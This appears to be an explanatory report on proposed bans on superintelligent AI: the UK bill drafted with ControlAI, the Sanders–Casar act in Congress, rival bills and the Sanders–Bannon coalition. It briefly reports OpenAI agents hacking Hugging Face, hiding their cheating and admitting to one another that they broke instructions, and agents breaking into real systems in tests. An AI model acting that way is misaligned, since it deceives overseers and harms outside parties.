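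The restrictions on skills might have a larger effect than the ban itself. Newer general-purpose models tend to be better at hacking because they are better at programming. Under the draft, if a developer's work had materially improved one of the dangerous skills, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer ignored the risk or took it unreasonably. Even so, a cautious company might stop training frontier models in Britain, so the bill could work much like a pause for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

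Companies that worked entirely abroad would be unaffected, so the draft also requires the government to seek an international ban. The government would have to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting at least twice a year and report annually on its negotiations. Because it would only have to "seek to secure" an agreement, it could comply for years without reaching one. Sobel conceded that the bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but argued that it would force the government to confront the threat.

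### Why the bill is unlikely to become law

A private member's bill is introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister. The government controls most of the timetable in the Commons, and private members' bills are allotted only a limited number of Fridays. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law and another MP speak against it. The Commons usually lets such bills proceed to the next stage without a vote, so the introduction of Sobel's bill isn't evidence that most MPs agree with it.

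These bills then wait behind others for debating time. If time runs out, a single MP can block one by shouting "object". The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* gives lack of time and government support as the main reasons private members' bills rarely become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that members often use them to draw attention to an issue.

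Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced an earlier bill to regulate AI in November 2023. It reached its final stage in the Lords in May 2024 but never reached the Commons, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*.

On September 11 more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, asking him to support Sobel's bill and pursue an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. ControlAI's statement had 93 supporters at Westminster in May. If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, about three-quarters of those supporters were willing to back a ban, but the share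 could be lower because some signatories may have been new.

The bill's second reading, when MPs would first debate its principles, was due on November 13, 2026. There seem to be no reports of a debate that day, and the bill has not become law.

### The government's position under Starmer and Burnham

Under Keir Starmer, prime minister from 2024 until Burnham replaced him, ministers said superintelligence should be taken seriously but proposed no law against it. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, wrote that its possible development "must be taken seriously" but that existing rules already regulate AI. Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, used the same words and pointed to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, whose role he described as building up evidence about the risks. Both answers appear on Parallel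 Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records.

Ministers remained noncommittal after the campaign passed 100 supporters. In January 2026 Lord Hunt, one of the signatories, asked about superintelligence in the Lords. The government replied that people still debate what it means and whether anyone can achieve it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In May Narayan told the Commons that the government favoured "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Under that approach, a medical regulator might check an AI tool that diagnoses cancer, but nobody would have to approve the training of the model behind it. Labour's manifesto promise, by contrast, was about the companies that develop the models.

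In July 2026 a peer asked about AI legislation. In the answer, on Westminster Brief, the minister mentioned a "regulation for growth Bill" intended to help Britain seize the opportunities of AI, which is almost the opposite of what ControlAI's supporters wanted.

Burnham gave AI more prominence, and his AI minister, still Narayan, attends cabinet meetings. But on the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government said a ban was not the "right approach". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Britain is also not among the 21 countries that issued the joint statement on AI.

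The government explained its position again on December 3, 2026, after David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked whether the foreign secretary had talked with the United States about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) that Burnham had called for international agreement on "four key guardrails" and would put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. He said the AI Security Institute would also publish details of new technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

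Elmore said the government would keep supporting the "safe and responsible development of advanced AI", but he did not list the guardrails or say whether Britain would support a power to halt development. An international agreement on guardrails could eventually be binding, but his answer did not commit the government to a pause, a compute cap or a ban.

### Whether the campaign changed policy

ControlAI changed what Parliament discusses. It drafted one bill, helped draft an amendment and won over the MP who introduced both. Its supporters also obtained two debates in the Lords. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative signatory, opened the one on January 8, 2026 by asking how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. According to the House of Lords Library, he cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about AI systems that might evade human control. One speaker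 urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and promote an international ban (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

There is much less evidence that the campaign changed government policy. Labour promised binding regulation before ControlAI began its briefings and still hasn't introduced it. The commitment that most closely matches a request concerns the G20 presidency. In September the letter's signatories asked Burnham to use the presidency to pursue a ban, and by December he had promised to put AI safety at the top of its agenda, though he offered guardrails rather than a ban. He might have made the same promise without ControlAI, since he had other reasons to act, including the OpenAI incident in July and the warnings from company heads in September.

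Another reason for doubt is that ControlAI has mostly persuaded people who don't write government bills. According to lgonza's post, the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Ministers heard the case for faster development far more often than the case for limits, though lgonza acknowledges that such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job and don't prove undue influence.

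Some legislators also reject the campaign's premise. In the Lords on February 3, 2026, a peer who had co-founded an association of small AI companies said that most experts expect artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all (Parallel Parliament (2026)). That forecast now looks slow. The peer also asked how the government would help such companies win public contracts, and the concern about jobs and investment is close to the government's own.

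The narrower measures the government says it is exploring would be a better test of ControlAI's influence. If they include a power to shut down data centres in an emergency, they will resemble a clause that ControlAI helped write but the Commons left out of the cyber security bill.

### Campaigns in other parliaments

ControlAI has begun to use the same method in Canada, the United States and Germany. By May 2026 one employee in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. lgonza credits these meetings with several parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence. ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and employees of more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. Work in Germany was also at an early stage. These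 figures are for briefings, while the 125 signatures in Britain are from supporters, so the two can't be compared.

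## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI in the meantime. It goes further than the bill Alex Sobel introduced in London two weeks earlier. Few colleagues have publicly joined Sanders and Casar. At least four of the 535 members of Congress have backed a pause or a ban, and no committee seems to have taken up their bill.

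### What the bill would do

The bill would make it illegal to develop or deploy superintelligence in the United States, and a new cabinet-level agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released on September 3, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban or the pause. They compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them. ControlAI's draft for Britain would allow life sentences for individuals but only fines for companies.

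The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A licensing system would then replace the pause, and any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

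While it lasted, the pause would work much like a compute cap at 10^25 operations, ten times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. About 3,000 H100 chips could perform that many operations in three months. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure as a threshold, so a training run that triggers extra safety duties in Europe would be illegal in the United States. Companies could still improve models below the threshold, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that better methods let them achieve more within that limit every year.

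The pause has no end date, which gives the president a lot of influence over its length. The president could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving some of the posts empty.

The bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The ban and the pause would not depend on other countries agreeing.

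### Whether current models already count as superintelligence

The bill would ban any system that met either an ability test or a danger test. The sponsors changed the ability test during September. Their summary covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Under the bill text released on September 23, as Stan describes it, a system meets this test only if it beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

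The later wording is narrower because it requires a model to beat people rather than just match them, and across most human abilities rather than a broad range of them. A model that only equals people at accounting, translation and programming might meet the earlier wording, but not the later one.

The summary doesn't specify whether "human" means a typical adult or a leading expert, and the answer changes a great deal. Here is how the best models of late 2026 would probably fare:

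| Wording | Compared with a typical adult | Compared with leading experts |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks (summary) | Very likely illegal | Arguable |
| Beats people in most domains or tasks (bill text) | Arguable | Probably legal |

The best current models write software, solve mathematical problems, translate, and answer questions about law and medicine better than a typical adult. Read literally, the summary's wording would therefore have banned products already on sale. Under the later wording, a prosecutor could still argue that these models beat a typical adult at most cognitive tasks. Defence lawyers would point to tasks the models do badly, such as running a long, open-ended project without supervision.

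The verdict could then depend on how the court divided up cognitive work. If it listed 100 tasks and a model beat people at 51 of them, the model would be illegal, but adding two tasks the model did badly would make it legal again. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid, so a definition like this would be risky for the sponsors too. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the new department to publish the tests it would use.

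The sponsors don't appear to think any existing product qualifies. Sanders talks about superintelligence as a future danger, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But the ability test in their summary is close to what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is usually considered a step below superintelligence. S. 2604, a Senate bill on national defence, defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That bill would have a committee prepare for AGI's effects on defence, whereas the ban described in the Sanders–Casar summary would have made it a crime to build a system that fits almost the same description.

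The later version is closer to academic usage. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities.

The danger test covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Like the definition in Sobel's bill, it doesn't depend on how a system compares with people at ordinary work. No model on the market seems to meet it. Developers can't safely let a model try to disempower humanity, so regulators would have to judge from narrower abilities such as hacking. The summary also listed "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, and much weaker systems might be able to do that.

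The bill's restrictions on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" could affect current models sooner than either test. These characteristics include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. The OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seem to have shown the kind of deception the bill describes. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

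It is less clear what would happen to such a model. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these characteristics. But Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, and according to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A strict ban would require OpenAI to withdraw a deceptive model, while supervision would let it retrain the model and keep selling it.

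### Status and supporters in December 2026

The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it. There seem to be no later reports of a number, a committee referral or other cosponsors. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and they will have to reintroduce it.

Members are already preparing for the next Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that AI bills are still waiting in committee and that Sanders recently declared a "national emergency" over AI, again urging colleagues to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Congressional progressives see the ban as a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

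Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including two named in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was not speaking for the company, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements are more specific than signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers asked only for the means to slow down, but they come from far fewer people.

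### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Opponents, including some Democrats, mainly argue that China would continue while the United States stopped. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called a moratorium "idiocy" in March 2026, arguing that China would move faster. Representative Sam Liccardo of California had made the same argument a month earlier, after Sanders called for a halt to data centre construction. He wrote in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) that slowing innovation would ensure that "China writes the rules for the next century".

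Sanders replies that the two countries can cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did when they negotiated a nuclear treaty. The comparison supports the bill's call for international agreements, but not a pause that would start before any agreement existed, since Reagan didn't give up American missiles before negotiating. Export controls on chips might slow Chinese developers, but the bill doesn't make the American pause depend on whether they work.

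Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. He argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason to prefer binding rules, but it doesn't address the objection about China, because a binding rule could be made conditional on China accepting a similar one.

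Another objection is that Americans would lose the benefits of more advanced AI. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and said more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar also expects medical breakthroughs from AI and says the bill leaves room for them. He is probably right about specialised tools, such as models that predict protein shapes, which have typically needed far less than 10^25 operations. Castro's case is stronger for general-purpose models that could help with every stage of research, because the pause would cover the largest of these and the ability test might eventually ban them.

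Some groups that worry about superintelligence want something narrower than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with pushing Congress to act but did not endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had called three weeks earlier for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. On the day the bill came out, Representative Ro Khanna, a California progressive, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

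In August, before Sanders announced the bill, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats with presidential ambitions whether they supported his call for company heads to stop building machines that humans can't control. None embraced it, and about half didn't respond. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising it: "A pause is fine — but then what?" (Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026)). The bill provides an answer on safety, because the pause would end in rules and charters, but it doesn't address Emanuel's own concern, which was the country's energy supply.

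Republicans have had little need to argue against the bill in detail, because they control both chambers and can decline to bring it to a vote. Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass and notes that lawmakers have struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules. President Trump opposes strict regulation, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both the House and the Senate. The bill faces these obstacles despite 68% public support in the Data for Progress poll.

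### Other federal proposals

Most rival proposals would regulate frontier AI while letting development continue. The best-known would require the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in September 2025.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
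| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley | Require federal testing of advanced AI and ban the deployment of systems whose developers don't comply | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 29, 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Sanders | Pause data centre construction | Introduced March 25, 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Jay Obernolte, a California Republican | Set rules for frontier developers and formally establish a federal AI standards centre | Discussion draft |
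| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican | Make developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm to users, and require reports on layoffs | Published outline |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Unveiled September 23, 2026 |

Hawley's bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up the testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to hand over detailed information about a model's training and design, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to the bill text on Congress.wiki. A company that complied could still train a larger model the next day. A developer that spends billions on data centres might also choose to pay $1 million a day to avoid a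 delay. The Sanders–Casar penalties would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

Even this narrower bill has struggled. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in mid-September 2026, after a summer of security incidents, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, describes consensus as elusive. The bills moving through the House earlier in the year were mostly meant to help small businesses adopt AI (Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill*).

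Obernolte's draft is closer to California's SB 53 than to a pause. Its defined terms include frontier developers, critical safety incidents and "independent verification organizations", according to an outline from his office. Blackburn's bill is mostly about harm to users and jobs. Its first two titles, as summarized in her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, contain nothing that would slow the training of more capable models.

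Other proposals would let the US government temporarily halt AI development on safety grounds. A British MP raised these proposals with ministers in December, and Newsweek mentions kill switches among the subjects of bills in committee. Such an emergency power would let developers continue until the government intervened, whereas the Sanders–Casar pause would require them to stop until the government let them resume.

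Republican leaders and the White House have put more effort into limiting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted to remove a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI from a spending bill. ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) called the vote a major setback for American leadership because companies would face a patchwork of conflicting rules. The White House has kept pushing to override state laws, and Trump signed an executive order on the subject in December 2025. The full name of Blackburn's bill also refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

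In a compromise, Republicans would probably want a federal AI law to replace state laws. If the federal rules were weaker than California's, frontier developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

### How many members of Congress support a pause, cap or ban

Nobody seems to have published a count of the members of Congress who support an AI pause or ban. The closest attempt is a database of members' public statements and bills on AI, compiled by a reporter at NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. It shows that views now largely follow party lines, with most Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. But a Democrat who wants guardrails may well oppose both a pause and a ban.

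Public statements and news reports identify four serving members:

- Sanders and Casar, who support both a pause and a ban
- Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whom Mowshowitz lists as a signer of the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence
- a congresswoman who called for a ban and a pause after the midterms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*

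These four members make up less than 1% of Congress, and Beyer is a doubtful case because his comment on the statement did not mention a prohibition. None of the four seems to have campaigned for a compute cap by name, though the pause that Sanders and Casar propose would work like one. The number of supporters is probably higher than four, since other progressives may have endorsed the bill without national coverage.

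The count leaves out members who support related measures. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads the data centre moratorium bill in the House, but in August her chief of staff declined to comment on Sanders's idea of halting the technology. Khanna supports a pause on data centre construction in three states. Hawley and Blumenthal want mandatory testing.

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter supporting a ban. The comparison with Congress somewhat exaggerates the difference in opinion, because ControlAI had far more staff recruiting legislators in Britain, and signing a letter was an easy way for them to take a position.

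Sanders's call for a data centre moratorium also had little support at first. Axios reports that he was the first member of Congress to back one, in late 2025, and that most Democrats asked about it at the time rejected it. By August 2026, candidates from both parties supported state-level pauses, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest centres. Support for a pause on training may not spread as quickly, because people living near data centres complain about them, but few voters would notice when a company started or stopped a training run.

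## The left-right alliance against superintelligence in the United States

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon shared a stage in Washington on September 15, 2026, eight days before Sanders unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence. Both men called for tighter limits on AI and attacked the companies that build it. They belong to an alliance of progressives, right-wing populists, religious leaders, trade unions, bereaved parents and AI safety groups. Its members have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public accepts it and scientists agree that developers can build it safely. They haven't agreed on a pause, and they differ over China and who should enforce any limits.

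Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute jokingly calls the alliance the "Bernie to Bannon coalition". Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that he had watched it emerge over the previous five months.

### What each part of the alliance wants

Progressives talk most about jobs and corporate power. Sanders told the Washington audience that AI could "eliminate tens of millions of jobs" (Stan, *Hit the brakes*, 2026). When he announced his bill, he said the future of humanity can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", according to Axios. He also fears a loss of control, and told AI companies in an August letter that nobody can "fully understand, predict or control" their technology (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026).

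Bannon attacks the same oligarchs in almost the same words, but he also appeals to national sovereignty. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, quotes his demand to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home.

Other conservatives are more concerned with the family. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, who accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Concern for the family has also reached Republicans in office. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced that Florida's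 governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companion apps.

Religious leaders share the worry about families, but they disagree about how far to restrict AI. Bishop Oscar Cantú, who heads the US Catholic bishops' AI task force, said in November that humans must remain in control of AI and that time to secure this is running out (Christian, 2026, *Humans must remain in control of AI, says bishop*). Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone of San Francisco, whose archdiocese includes part of Silicon Valley, had favoured continuing development more slowly and with some barriers, but he reconsidered after learning that AI agents had broken into real computer systems during security tests. InfoVaticana's *«Todavía estoy tratando de descifrar cuál es el enfoque correcto»* (2026) reports that he was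 still working out the right approach. He said that ideally everyone would agree to limit AI, but he feared that China would gain an advantage if the United States slowed down alone.

Unions want workers to keep their jobs and have some say over AI. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wants elected officials to promise to "make safety as important as innovation". She points to her union's agreement with Microsoft, which protects students' data and gives teachers more information about the technology. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that Teamsters president Sean O'Brien wants the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi. A company could satisfy both unions without delaying its next model.

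Parents' groups have a more specific goal. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wants Congress to protect children from both AI and social media. She told *Scoop* that "we don't trade lives" and that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good children's safety law (Curi, 2026).

The AI safety organisations in the alliance, including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, are the members most concerned with superintelligence itself. But in public they often use their allies' arguments. When Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, called the movement "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans", his examples were harm to children, lost jobs and the power of a few billionaires, not extinction.

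### The declaration

The alliance's main shared text is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. Its supporters drafted it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) dates the meeting to January 26–28 and credits the preamble to the institute. The institute published the declaration on March 4. InfoVaticana reported more than 1.1 million signatures by September.

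Both Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed the declaration. Other signatories include the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The organisations that signed include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation.

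One principle repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence from the October 2025 statement. Another, which could affect companies sooner, rules out AI designed so that it can copy itself, resist shutdown or "autonomously self-improve", with no condition for lifting the ban. Staff at the leading companies wrote in July that their employers may be close to automating AI research. A law based on this principle could therefore stop work already under way, whereas the California bill on self-improving AI would only limit how much computing power companies devote to it.

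The signers did not ask for a pause or a compute cap. Most of the other principles concern current products and the companies that make them, with measures such as labels on AI-generated content, safety tests for chatbots, legal liability for developers and criminal penalties for some executives.

Because supporters endorse all 33 principles together, a signature doesn't show which ones they would fight for. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration's "animating vision" but said that some liability and competition provisions would need more work. A signature is also weak evidence of support for a particular bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI signed the declaration but declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban six months later. His positions are consistent, since the declaration's prohibition is conditional and the bill's is permanent.

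In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters about the principles, 83% supported the most popular one, that humanity must remain in control of AI. Hardin reports that 77% wanted to stop companies exploiting children through emotional attachment to AI. A smaller majority, 69%, supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. The difference in support may be one reason the campaign leads with children and human control.

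### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute organised the September meeting, called the Pro-Human Assembly, and about 300 people attended. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026) describes the meeting's purpose as convincing Congress to act faster. The timing was good for the organisers because several heads of AI companies had endorsed a slower pace the weekend before.

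Besides Sanders and Bannon, the announced speakers included:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican behind one of the rival AI bills, and Greg Casar
- Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who has worked on AI safety
- Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears
- Weingarten and other union leaders
- Cordileone and Kim, who took part in a panel of religious leaders
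- Garcia and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt

Sanders told the audience that "when you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes". He asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping at their summit the following week, under which both countries would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon spoke next and said Congress would take too long. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports his reasoning that legislation would be "enormously complicated" because the technology, its opportunities and its dangers are all complicated. He wanted Trump to act by executive order or similar means.

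There seem to be no reports of a new joint text from the Assembly, so the March declaration remains the best guide to the views its members share. A day later, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI, according to Stan. Including Warren, at least five serving members of Congress have supported a pause or a ban.

### What they agree on and what divides them

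The table compares the declaration with the positions of prominent members and Assembly speakers.

| Issue | Agreed in the declaration | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A conditional prohibition | Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, Steinhauser something milder |
| Pause on advanced AI | Nothing | Sanders and Casar want one now; Cordileone is undecided |
| Government powers | Independent oversight, with authority to prohibit some systems | Sanders wants Congress to act, Bannon the president |
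| New federal agency | Nothing | Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet department |
| China | Nothing | Sanders wants a treaty, Bannon a complete cut-off from American chips |
| Data centres | Nothing | Sanders wants a national pause on construction |
| Jobs and incomes | AI's benefits "should be shared broadly" | No agreed taxes, payments or job protections |
| Children | Tests for chatbots and a ban on exploiting emotional attachment | Cordileone would keep children away from chatbots; the teachers' union negotiates terms for AI in schools |

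On paper, the alliance supports a superintelligence ban with conditions. Some members also support a pause, but the alliance as a whole does not. Its members agree most in opposing AI companies' power and their freedom from legal liability.

The disagreement about China matters most for a global limit. Sanders needs Beijing's cooperation, and Bannon wants to end nearly all technological contact with China. The two positions aren't completely incompatible, because the Sanders–Casar bill lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad, and a president could cut off chips first and then offer to restore them in exchange for inspections. But Bannon did not present the cut-off as a bargaining tool, and Chinese leaders would have less reason to accept a treaty from a government that had promised never to sell them chips again.

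A president can act within days, but a successor can cancel an executive order, and a president can't create new crimes or permanently fund a department. Congress can do both, but it rarely agrees on anything so large. Bannon's plan also depends on persuading Trump, who opposes strict regulation of AI.

### Local opposition to data centres

Many more Americans have joined the campaign against data centres than have attended meetings about superintelligence. Axios sees the same political realignment in that campaign, which also involves Sanders and Bannon. The campaign can slow the growth of computing power, but mostly as a side effect.

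Neighbours of data centres typically object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise and the loss of farmland. A company could satisfy every safety group in the alliance without resolving these objections. A developer can meet many of them by paying for its own power supply, recycling its cooling water or choosing another site, but this would not reassure someone who fears superintelligence, since a quiet, solar-powered data centre can train the same model.

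The effect on AI depends on how many projects opponents delay and for how long. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If protests delayed every new site worldwide by three months, capacity at any later date would be about 26% lower. If they delayed a quarter of the sites, it would be 6% or 7% lower. Such delays would hurt the companies, but capacity would grow at the same rate afterward. A town that rejects one project has far less effect, especially if the developer builds in the next county.

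A state moratorium, like the one-year halt New York has passed for the largest centres, is harder to avoid, but developers can still move to another state. A national moratorium like the one Sanders proposes would leave only sites abroad, but companies could still use the centres they already have. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 30,000 H100 chips for three months, and the largest companies own many more. A company short of new capacity could also serve fewer customers and continue training, so the moratorium might affect users before it slowed the development of more powerful models.

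The data-centre campaign's main value to the alliance may be political. It brings people to public meetings who would never sign a statement about superintelligence, and it gives local officials a decision they have the power to make. But these supporters may leave once their own problem is solved. If a developer agrees to lower a town's electricity bills, for example, its residents may no longer object to AI.

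### The lawsuit by Public Citizen and others

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had signed the declaration, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The suit seeks to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Such a court order would impose a pause on five leading American developers without a vote in Congress, and would go further than anything in the declaration.

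The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Under the main California law, a court can order a business to stop an unfair practice even if no other law forbids it. But private plaintiffs generally have to show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, and the harm these plaintiffs fear most has not happened yet. Advocacy groups can sometimes meet the requirement by showing that they spent their own resources responding to the practice.

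The warnings are useful evidence because the companies can hardly deny a danger they described themselves. They can still argue that warning about a risk isn't an admission of unfair conduct, and that they asked for a coordinated slowdown because stopping alone would leave development to their rivals. An order against these five companies would not bind Chinese developers. The judge would also have to decide which models are too advanced, a problem that has already troubled the sponsors of the ban in Congress.

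A victory could give executives a reason to keep their worries private if courts treat public warnings as grounds for stopping a company's work. No ruling seems to have been reported so far.

### Is AI still unpolarised?

Sanders told the Assembly that regulating AI is neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". Public opinion partly supports him. Almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans told the AI Policy Institute that companies should hold off on AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The party gap on data centres narrowed in 2026, from 18 points in Annenberg's winter survey to 15 in the summer, because opposition grew faster among Republicans.

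The partisan gap is much larger on the general pace of development. In AP-NORC's September poll, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast. One explanation is that respondents' answers to this question partly reflect their opinion of the current government, while a question about controlling smarter-than-human AI has less to do with Trump. The gap may also have grown since the 2023 surveys, which found no such gap on pauses and bans, though their questions were different.

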